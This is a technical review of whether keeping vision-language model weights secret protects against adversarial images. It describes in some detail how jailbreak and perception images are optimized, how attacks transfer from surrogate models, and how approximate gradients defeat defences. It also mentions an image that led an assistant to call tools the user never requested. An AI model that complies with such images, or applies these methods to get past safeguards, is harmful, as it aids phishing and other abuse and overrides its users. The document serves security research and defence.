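# Closed Model Weights as Protection Against Optimized Image Attacks on Multimodal AI

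## Background: how optimized images are made and what closed weights deny the attacker

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read receipts, screen uploaded pictures and operate software from screenshots. Like other neural networks, a VLM computes its answers using weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Outsiders can send inputs to a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and read its answers, but they cannot download its weights.

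An optimized image is one whose pixels an algorithm has adjusted to cause a chosen error or behaviour in a model. Most of the literature calls it an "adversarial image" or "adversarial example". The most direct way to make one requires the model's weights, so keeping them private should help. How much it helps depends on what an attacker can still do without the weights, which in turn depends on how a language model processes images.

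### From pixels to words

A typical VLM has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what is in it. The connector converts those vectors into input for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole chain as

$$y = L(M(f(I)), T)$$

where $I$ is the image, $f$ the vision encoder, $M$ the connector, $L$ the language model, $T$ the user's text and $y$ the answer.

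When Qwen2.5-VL, the open-weight predecessor of Qwen3-VL, receives a photograph 448 pixels on each side, its encoder cuts the photograph into 32 rows of 32 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and computes a vector for each of the 1,024 patches. *Better Supervised Fine-tuning for VQA* (2025) describes how the connector, a small two-layer network, joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and maps each group to a single vector of the size that the language model uses for words. The resulting 256 "visual tokens" go into the language model's context beside the words of the question, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the model handles them like any other token.

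The language model never receives the photograph, only the encoder's vectors for it. If the vectors for a photograph of a dog on a beach come to resemble those for a cat on a sofa, the language model will probably describe a cat on a sofa, however capable it is. Every step from pixels to answer is ordinary arithmetic, so anyone with the weights can calculate how the answer would shift if one pixel got slightly brighter.

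Newer designs add some complexity but keep much the same structure. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes extra connectors that carry vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3.5 trained on images and text together from the start, but it still has a vision encoder that feeds visual tokens to a language model, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes.

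### How gradients guide the changes

In training, an algorithm scores the model's output with a number called the loss, where lower is better. It then computes the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

An attacker can run the same machinery with the weights frozen and the pixels free to move. In its simplest form, one step is

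$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the useful direction for changing each pixel value, $\alpha$ is the step size, and "clip" moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. A few hundred repetitions are often enough, and the attacker doesn't need to understand why the resulting image works.

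The loss determines what an optimized image makes the model do. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized images to make models comply with harmful requests. They paired harmful requests with compliant answers and defined the loss as the improbability of those answers given the requests and the image. In one of their datasets, every target answer began with "Sure" and restated the request. They ran each optimization for 50,000 steps but jailbroke every model they attacked in fewer than 500, whether or not its language model had been safety-trained. Jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

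They conjecture that an image gives the attacker far more possibilities to search than text does. A colour image 512 pixels square holds 786,432 values with 256 settings each, or roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images. A typical optimized text suffix of 20 tokens has something like $10^{100}$ possibilities. The figure of under 500 steps comes from small research systems with language models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, so it is not a measurement of GPT-6 Astra. It is still the natural starting assumption for attacks made with access to the weights.

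A loss that skips the language model takes less compute to optimize. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust one picture until an encoder gives it nearly the same vector as a second, target picture. They use four encoders from CLIP, a public family of models that learned to match pictures with captions. In a light configuration, the method takes about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card.

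### What a budget of 8 or 16 means

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make to any of these numbers. With a budget of 16, a value of 128 can become anything from 112 to 144, a shift of up to about 6% of the scale. With a budget of 8, the shift is up to about 3%. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack can change every pixel at once. Papers write the limit as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change and $\epsilon$ is the budget.

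People often notice such changes at a budget of 16, although researchers tend to call them imperceptible. Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures and asked which were which. Participants caught 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at 8, and correctly identified more than 90% of the untouched ones. They knew they were looking for tampering, unlike someone scrolling through a marketplace. Smaller changes also make the attack much less effective. Against GPT-6 Astra, the method's success rate fell from 68% at a budget of 16 to 44% at 8 and 13% at 4.

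### Two goals, two kinds of victim

A perception attack makes the model see something other than what a person sees. Suppose a seller on a second-hand site alters a photograph of a phone with a cracked screen so that buyers' shopping assistants describe the screen as intact. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) calls this kind of attack targeted, because the attacker wants one particular false description. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any description that misses the main content.

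An image jailbreak makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For example, a user asks for a phishing message that imitates a bank, attaches an optimized image, and gets the message.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The developer is trying to restrain its own customer, and the harm falls on whoever receives the phishing message. A perception attack may instead target someone else's assistant, an agent that acts on what it finds on web pages, or a platform's image filter, so the victim is the user or the platform. This changes what the attacker can do. A jailbreaking user can try image after image, read every answer, and doesn't have to hide the picture from anyone. A perturbation budget therefore hardly matters, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted all 256 settings of every pixel value as available. The dishonest seller may get only one try and never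 sees the system's answers, and human buyers will look at the picture too.

Some attacks combine features of perception attacks and jailbreaks. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), lists "control" attacks as a separate family. In one experiment it describes, an image caused an assistant to call tools such as a calendar when the user's text had not requested it. The victim is someone other than the attacker, as in a perception attack, but the attacker has to force a specific output from the language model, as in a jailbreak.

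### What the attacker can reach

An attacker who cannot compute gradients on the target has two alternatives. The first is to optimize an image on a surrogate (an accessible model) and rely on transfer, where an image optimized on one model also works on another. The second is a query-based attack, which improves an image using only the target's answers. Which of these the attacker can use depends on their level of access.

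| The attacker has | What that permits |
|---|---|
| Full weights | White-box attacks: exact gradients through all three parts, for either goal |
| A component that the target shares with a public model | Exact gradients through that component, guesswork about the rest |
| Answers with token probabilities | Query-based attacks with a fine-grained score to follow; transfer |
| Text answers only | Query-based attacks with a much coarser signal; transfer, with a chance to test images first |
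| No access | Transfer, blind |

The shared component is usually the vision encoder. Qwen3-VL's developers, for example, started from the published weights of an encoder called SigLIP-2 and trained it further, so SigLIP-2 is closely related but not identical to the encoder inside the model. Papers label this level of access inconsistently. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* calls an attacker who has only the encoder "white-box", while *PA-Attack* (2026) calls the same situation "gray-box". Anyone comparing success rates across papers therefore has to check what the attacker had access to.

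Token probabilities help an attacker because they can reveal progress that doesn't show in the text. A small change to a few pixels will usually leave a refusal word for word the same, so the attacker learns nothing from it. If the service also reports that the probability of "Sure" as the first word rose from 0.001% to 0.002%, the attacker can tell that the change helped. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) documents an interface that returned the log probability of every output token, along with up to five likely alternatives at each position.

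Developers' complaints suggest that access to log probabilities (logprobs) is being restricted. An error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports getting them with reasoning switched off. A user of Google's models reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs but the newer models do not. These user reports may not cover every product or customer.

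Zhang and colleagues separate two hurdles for an attacker at the bottom of the table. The image must first disturb an encoder that the attacker has never had access to. The disturbance must then persist through the target's connector and language model and change the output text.

Closed weights prevent an attacker from computing gradients directly on the target. The attacker can still use surrogates, queries and shared components, and can compute those gradients again if the weights leak. The protection from closed weights is the drop in success, for a given goal and perturbation budget, between an attacker who has the weights and an equally determined one who has only the other methods. There is no reason to expect the same drop for jailbreaks and perception attacks, since the jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues almost never transferred, while many perception attacks do. Even a large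 drop does not settle whether to rely on secrecy, because under Kerckhoffs's principle a system should stay safe when everything but its key is public.

### Counting successes

Nearly all the evidence on that drop consists of attack success rates, the share of attempts that a study's judge counts as successful. The judge is usually a program or another AI model, and its definition of success can affect the rate more than the attack does.

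*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the starkest example, using text jailbreaks. The researchers translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three open-weight models. The measured success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a judge model looked for specific and convincing answers. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English, which contained no refusal but gave no help with the request.

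The choice of judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, can reverse a ranking of models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look like the more vulnerable model.

Perception attacks have the same problem in a milder form, because a description can be partly wrong. Zhao and colleagues listed keywords for each target picture and checked how many appeared in GPT-6 Astra's answers. The attack succeeded 69% of the time if a quarter of the keywords sufficed, 50% if half did, and 20% if all had to appear. Their headline figure of 60% counts any score above 0.3 from a judge model as a success. Results also vary between runs. In two of the paper's comparisons, both with a budget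 of 16 and the same set of encoders, the attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was 76% and 58%.

Repeated tries also raise the chance of success. If each independent attempt works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect without any attack. In their main benchmark, no plain harmful request to Llama 2 succeeded under the stricter judge. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one answer that counted as a success.

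A success rate needs a baseline, which is the rate for the same requests with an ordinary image or no image. Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates vary by about 10 percentage points in either direction from random sampling alone, without any optimized image. They also checked an example that an earlier paper had showcased as a transferred image jailbreak, a fake news story about a political candidate. When they sent the same request to the same model with no image, they got almost the same story.

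## Security theory: whether weights can serve as a secret

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the translation that Gantmann and Akhawe quote in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The third requires, among other things, that correspondents be able to change the key at will, a clause that Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget.

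Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean secrecy about the tables, code dictionaries and machines that encrypt a message. The French army of his day relied on a code dictionary. He objected that if too many people held such a secret, any battle one of them fought in could expose it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, so that only the key had to stay secret.

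Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to discover their system eventually. An interceptor often doesn't know which cipher the sender chose, but Shannon replied to this objection that the choice can count as part of the key. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! possible keys, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$. An interceptor who has to consider three kinds of cipher has three families of keys to search instead of one, so hiding the design helps about as much as a very short key.

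### What makes a good secret

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. If a classifier adds the same secret list of random numbers to every output, it fails the second condition, because anyone who knows roughly what an output should have been can subtract that and read off the list. Random numbers that the classifier draws afresh for each input are a legitimate secret, because learning one set doesn't help with the next.

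A cryptographic key meets both conditions. A hidden design usually fails the first, because replacing it means building a new system, and it often fails the second too. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways enemies obtain cipher systems.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since the attacker must first work out how it operates. They object to obscurity as the main protection because it leaves flaws in place, creates a false sense of security, and prevents outsiders who might have reported the flaws from examining the system.

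### How weights compare with a key

Nobody will guess the weights of a frontier model, and even its developer probably couldn't reproduce them. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that running the same training process twice on the same data yields different weights. But the size of a secret is a poor guide to how hard it is to recover. A substitution cipher has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of encrypted English are enough to identify the right one, given unlimited time.

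A model's answers leak information too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work in which attackers extracted approximate weights or details of the architecture through an ordinary query interface. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also names side channels, unintended traces of a computation such as its timing, as a source of leaks. Recovering a complete frontier model by these methods would be much harder than recovering part of one, so on this criterion weights still look more like a key than a design.

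Secret weights differ from a cryptographic key because an attacker may not need their exact values. In a modern cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish. An attacker targeting a VLM only needs a useful direction in which to change the pixels, and a surrogate model may supply one. Perception attacks transfer from surrogates much more often than image jailbreaks do, so secret weights could work much like a key against jailbreaks and like a hidden design against perception attacks.

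Replacing a leaked cipher key costs almost nothing, whereas closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers regularly release new models, but if a new model keeps the old one's vision encoder, the old model's leaked weights would remain a good surrogate for it.

Ordinary VLM weights contain no separate key that can be replaced, but some researchers have tried to add one to neural networks. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a defence with a public algorithm and a data transformation that depends on a secret key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes embedding polynomial functions as keys in image classifiers, so that images built against one copy fail on a copy with a different key. According to the same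 paper, though, giving every unit its own key would be impractical in mass-market products that sell for a few dollars.

Many people and machines also hold the weights. Every server that answers users needs access to a copy, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that training a large model takes many teams, which leaves many people with access. Kerckhoffs had a similar worry about the code dictionary. The paper recommends granting access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it, and eventually keeping weights encrypted even while the model runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

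### What secrecy takes away from attackers

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should not depend on secrecy, but that doesn't mean a company with a flawed model should publish the weights. Zingg and colleagues argue that publication would generally help attackers more than defenders.

The argument for keeping weights secret starts from a difference between models and software. Publishing source code lets outsiders find bugs, which the developer can usually fix by changing a few lines. Nobody knows how to repair a model that precisely. Further safety training often fails to remove a weakness and sometimes only hides it better, while retraining from scratch is very expensive. Anyone who has downloaded the vulnerable version can also keep using it, and a jailbreaking user has no reason to install a fix because the victims are other people. Publishing weights therefore gives attackers exact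 gradients without giving defenders the quick repairs that justify openness in software.

With a closed model, every attempt must pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can log it, limit the number of queries, filter the answer, close the account or withdraw the model. An attacker who improves an image by trial and error must send many similar images, and a monitor can look for that pattern. Blind transfer gives a monitor much less to detect, since one image may be enough.

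Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) built a defence around these advantages in *PubDef*. They consider the white-box attacker unrealistic and instead assume one who can download public models but can't train one or send long series of queries. So they trained image classifiers to resist attack images made using a few public models. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack they tried, compared with 36% for the best comparable classifier trained to withstand white-box attacks. On unaltered photographs, the new classifier was only about two percentage points less accurate than an undefended one. A developer who can rule out white-box attackers can therefore make a classifier robust with a much smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

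### Why secrecy may be worth little by itself

The same experiment also shows that secrecy can achieve little without such training. Sitawarin and colleagues' attackers had no access to the undefended classifier's weights, yet the strongest transfer attack reduced its accuracy to 0% on ImageNet and two other datasets. The test favoured the attacker, who could choose the best combination from 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. The public models also all performed the same classification task as the target. A VLM that writes free text and learned partly from private data may be harder to attack.

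Shared training data may explain why attacks transfer between models that different companies trained separately. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) suggests that models rely on image features that seem uninformative to people but help with the training task. Companies train many large models on overlapping collections of pictures from the public internet, so the models may pick up some of the same features. An attacker who learns to manipulate those features on a public model could then reuse much of that work against a closed one.

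A defender of secrecy could reply that criminals rarely seem to use these methods. The best evidence for this comes from other areas of security. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites similar findings about intrusion detection, where software looks for signs of hacking in network traffic. But it also notes that the most practical attacks on these systems are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. If attackers can succeed with simple changes, the absence of known gradient attacks is little evidence that secret weights would stop them. It reflects how much effort attackers have made so far, and they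 may make more once the easier methods stop working or the rewards grow.

The computation an attack requires is weak protection for a similar reason. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish a cipher that would take more computation to break than anyone has from a defence that can be broken in a few days on graphics cards. By that standard, the 24 seconds per image that Zhao and colleagues needed on a consumer card is no barrier.

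Later attackers also need less effort than the first. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a cipher was good enough if it took three or four hours to break. He answered that once the enemy had broken one message, they could immediately read every later message in the same key. Attack software is similar, because one team develops it and others can download it. Transfer attacks have also improved considerably since 2023.

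### Defences that only hid the gradients

Many early defences of image classifiers hid gradients, sometimes by accident, without removing the underlying weakness. The usual attack then stalled, which made these defences look strong.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes one way an attacker can get around a defended model's misleading gradients, which is to build images on a different model and transfer them. In the case it illustrates, the transferred images were more effective than images built directly on the defended model. Someone attacking a closed VLM through a surrogate does essentially the same thing.

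Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that approximate gradients can also be enough. Suppose a defence puts a filter $g$ in front of a classifier $f$. The filter cleans up the image but contains a step, such as rounding, that blocks the gradient. Because the filter changes the image only slightly, $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The attacker can run the image through the real filter and then compute the gradient as if the filter weren't there:

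$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. When a defence altered images at random, the attackers averaged the gradient over many such alterations.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers' new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. Four of the seven, tested without any additional defence, fell to 0% accuracy. One of the two that did not hide gradients was adversarial training, which trains a model on optimized images until it classifies them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy on small photographs at a perturbation budget of 8.

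This history isn't a direct test of closed weights, because Athalye and colleagues knew the weights and design of each defence and could tailor their approximations to it. An outsider attacking GPT-6 Astra has to hope that some public model resembles it closely enough for an attack to transfer. In both cases, a failed gradient attack is poor evidence that no harmful image exists.

Carlini and colleagues turned the lesson into a standard for evaluating defences, under which the evaluator should assume that attackers know how the defence works and should design new attacks to defeat it. They see no justification for testing against attackers who are unaware of the defence. They accept that a study of one spam filter, facing outsiders without direct access, needs a different evaluation from a study of a self-driving car's worst-case errors. An evaluation can therefore legitimately assume that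 attackers lack the weights, provided it still assumes that they know about the defence and will adapt their attacks to it.

Nasr and colleagues found that many developers of defences for language models had not followed this advice. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A near-zero success rate against a closed VLM should be treated as weak evidence of security until capable attackers have tried hard to raise it.

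### Two tests of real protection

Secrecy protects a model to the extent that attack success rates stay low as attacks improve. Suppose white-box attacks on a model succeed 90% of the time and the best transfer attack succeeds 5% of the time. If better surrogates and algorithms raise the transfer rate to 60% within two years, most of the original gap was due to immature attacks. If the rate stays near 5% after several teams have designed attacks for that model, secrecy is probably denying attackers information they need. The comparison is valid only if the goal, the perturbation budget and the judge stay the same. It also requires a white-box success rate, which only the developer can measure on a closed model, so outsiders have to estimate the gap from open-weight models.

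Real protection should also survive partial disclosure. A researcher can give the attacker the vision encoder, an earlier version of the model or the token probabilities, and measure how much the success rate rises. If it barely rises, the parts that remain secret are protecting the model, as a key would. If the encoder alone brings success close to the white-box rate, keeping the other billions of weights private adds little protection against that attack. Some developers have already disclosed the encoder by building their model on a public one.

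## Controlled experiments: image jailbreaks between open models

Open-weight models let researchers directly compare white-box attacks with transfer attacks. A researcher optimizes an image on one model, then tests it on a second model, treated as if it were closed, and measures how much of the effect remains. The researcher can also choose how the two models differ, and so find out which shared parts allow an attack to transfer.

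In a study published at ICLR in 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a public suite that combines a few vision encoders with a few language models under one training procedure. The team trained 18 more by joining each of six language models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma, to each of three encoder set-ups. Two models can therefore share an encoder, a language model, both or neither.

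### The loss and the score

The attack adjusts a single image to minimize one loss over $N$ harmful requests and $M$ attacked models:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{image}) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_m\big(\text{answer}_n \mid \text{request}_n, \text{image}\big)$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ assigns to a prewritten compliant answer. The sums run over all requests and all models, so the same image has to work for every combination. Researchers call an image that works across many requests "universal". This kind is the most convenient for an attacker, who can build it once and attach it to any request.

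The requests came from three datasets. AdvBench, whose answers are formulaic, supplied 416 requests for optimizing and 104 for testing. The researchers made a second set of the same size by hand-editing Anthropic's records of people provoking models. Claude 3 Opus wrote the requests for the largest set, which covered 51 harmful topics and had about 48,000 requests for optimizing and 12,000 for testing. Claude refused to write the answers, so the researchers got them from Llama 3, whose safety training they found fairly easy to get around.

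To measure success, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim), then rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. They call the result the harmful-yet-helpful score. The percentages below are therefore average ratings, not attack success rates. For example, 87.5% corresponds to an average rating of 4.5. The researchers also tried two classifiers for harmful text, but dropped them because their results often differed from the researchers' own judgments of the answers.

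The strict score matters because Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that image jailbreaks do transfer between open VLMs. They counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even gibberish. They also started from pictures of harmful objects, such as a grenade, and accepted answers that partly described the picture. They reported a success rate of about 25% on one target, LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues got roughly the same rate from their own models without any attack.

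### Thirty single models and three groups of eight

The team attacked 30 VLMs one at a time, varying the dataset and starting each image from either random noise or an ordinary photograph. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimized on within a few hundred steps but had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing a vision encoder or language model made no difference, and neither did safety training of the language model.

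Attackers usually respond to poor transfer by optimizing an image on several models at once, on the theory that an image that works on many models must exploit something they share. This approach helps against image classifiers and in text jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues built three groups of eight VLMs and optimized one image per group. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests it had not been optimized for, but it did not jailbreak any model outside the group. Running the optimization for much longer did not improve transfer.

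This result favours closed weights even when part of the model is disclosed, because an attacker could have the target's exact vision encoder and still gain almost nothing. The targets also weren't well defended. According to the study's survey, none of the VLMs had received safety training after image input was added, and some were built on language models with no safety training at all.

### How similar two models have to be

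After images failed to transfer between ordinary pairs of models, the researchers tried models that differed in only one detail of their training. They started with four VLMs that shared a CLIP encoder, a 7-billion-parameter language model and the connector's random starting values. The first was trained on a standard set of image questions and answers, and the other three on that set plus one or two more. An image optimized against the first model raised the harmfulness score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself. On the original five-point scale, the average rating rose from 1.6 to between 2.6 and 3.4. The answers were noticeably more harmful but well short of a full jailbreak.

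Next, the researchers trained one VLM for longer on the same data. They optimized an image against the version trained for one pass through the data, then tested it on versions trained for 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. The effect faded steadily. By the third pass the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that an image built on leaked weights could be much less effective against the model's successor. However, an attacker with the leaked weights would have other options, such as training the model further to imitate the successor.

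Another comparison changed only the order of training. Developers commonly train the connector alone while the language model stays frozen, and then train the two together. Prismatic's creators had found that training both together from the start works equally well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image built on a VLM trained in one stage did not transfer to a two-stage VLM with the same encoder, language model and starting values.

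In the last experiment, they pooled all nine of these closely related models, picked one as the target, and optimized an image on some of the others.

| Models attacked | Effect on a closely related target |
|---|---|
| 1 relative | Weak to partial transfer |
| 2 closest relatives | Better transfer |
| All 8 relatives | Almost as high a score as a direct attack |
| All 8 relatives, two-stage target | No transfer |

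Optimizing the image on eight unrelated models had been useless, while using eight related models worked nearly as well as using the target's own weights. Similarity to the target therefore mattered much more than the number of models. But these conditions favored the attacker. For example, when the target was the version trained for 1.5 passes, the group included the versions just before and just after it. Someone attacking GPT-6 Astra has no such group of related models. The closest practical case is a closed product fine-tuned from a public model, where the attacker can at least download the public model.

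The exception in the last row is the best clue to the mechanism. Training the connector alone first means that it starts joint training with different values. The connectors in all eight attacked models started from the same values and went straight into joint training, unlike the connector in the two-stage target. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that how a VLM passes the encoder's output into its language model is critical to transfer.

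### The same result in a different architecture

The Prismatic models all attach a separate vision encoder to a pretrained language model. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Chameleon, which was trained on text and images together. Chameleon turns pictures, like text, into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with 1,024 tokens per picture. Choosing the nearest token is a rounding step, which blocks the gradient. The team trained a small network to approximate this step and passed the gradient through the network instead, a variant of the method Athalye and colleagues had used on image classifiers.

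They did not limit how much the attack could change an image. With the approximation switched on, their best universal images jailbroke the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on 72.5% of 80 test requests. The same images never succeeded on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon. On LLaVA-1.6, a VLM of the usual design, the success rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request.

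Rando and colleagues also tested text suffixes made with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 method that uses gradients to choose a short string of tokens, often gibberish, to append to a request. The best suffix built on the small Chameleon worked on 41.3% of requests to LLaVA-1.6, but another, optimized on more requests, did slightly worse than no attack. The text attack could therefore transfer between these two models, though inconsistently, while the images could not.

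Two details weaken the image result. First, in tests with one image per request, images made with one version of the approximating network succeeded 70.0% of the time with the network switched on, but 0% of the time when Chameleon processed them normally. An image that fails on its own source model under normal conditions is a poor test of transfer. Images made with the other version still succeeded 47.5% of the time under normal processing, so their failure to transfer is stronger evidence. Second, the larger Chameleon was an unusually hard target. It refused 98.8% of the requests when there was no attack, and even the best text suffix had a success rate of only 6.3%.

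### Too many images that work

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that images do worse than short strings of text because there are so many more possible images. There are about $10^{1{,}894{,}000}$ images of the size they used and at most about $10^{104}$ GCG suffixes, by a more exact count than the round figures given earlier.

To see why this might hurt transfer, suppose that one suffix in $10^{20}$ (an invented figure) jailbreaks a given model, and that success on one model is independent of success on another. About $10^{84}$ suffixes would work on one model and $10^{4}$ on five, but probably none would work on six. If an attacker still finds a suffix that works on six, the independence assumption must be wrong and the suffix is exploiting something the models share, so it has a good chance of working on a seventh.

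Even if working images were far rarer, say one in $10^{1{,}000}$ for each model, eight unrelated requirements would still leave about $10^{1{,}886{,}000}$ images. The optimizer can satisfy each model through a different quirk, without finding a weakness they all share. This fits the finding that jailbreaking eight models took no longer than jailbreaking one and reached the same loss. It also explains why adding more models to the group would be a slow way to improve transfer. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks* suggests constraining the image or changing the optimization instead, but does not test this. Some later attacks do this, including the one in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which restricts the search so that the image fits its surrogate less closely.

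The size of the search space can't be the whole explanation. Perception attacks with a perturbation budget of 8 transfer even to commercial models, although that budget still allows up to 17 settings for each colour value, or about $10^{968{,}000}$ possible versions of a picture this size. The attack's goal probably matters too. A perception attack pushes the encoder's vectors towards those of another real picture, and every VLM has learned to interpret the vectors of real pictures. A jailbreak image can instead push the vectors anywhere that happens to make one particular language model comply.

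### Attacks on data and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general explanation. It distinguishes data-space attacks, which change a model's input, from representation-space attacks, which change the numbers the model computes internally. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, so a change to the input should affect them similarly. But each model may arrange its internal numbers differently, so a change tailored to one arrangement should not work well in another.

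Suppose two toy networks each represent a picture with two numbers, one for how dangerous it looks and one for how bright it is, and output only the danger number. The first network stores danger in position one and the second stores it in position two, but both give the same output for any picture. If an attacker adds 5 to position one inside each network, the first network's output rises, while the second's stays the same because only its brightness number has changed.

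The proof generalizes this. Let a network compute a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and combine them into one output using weights $w$, so that $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network rearranges the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and compensates in its output weights:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w, \qquad \tilde f(x) = \tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot Q Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$$

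The two networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones, so a data-space attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$. These changes are equal only if $Q$ happens to preserve the component of $\delta$ along $w$.

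Gupta and colleagues then ask how much survives when $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. For an attack of a fixed size, the most effective $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. $R$ is positive half the time and negative half the time, so whether the attack pushes the second network in the intended direction is a coin toss. Its average is 0 and its variance is $1/H$. Strong transfer is exponentially unlikely:

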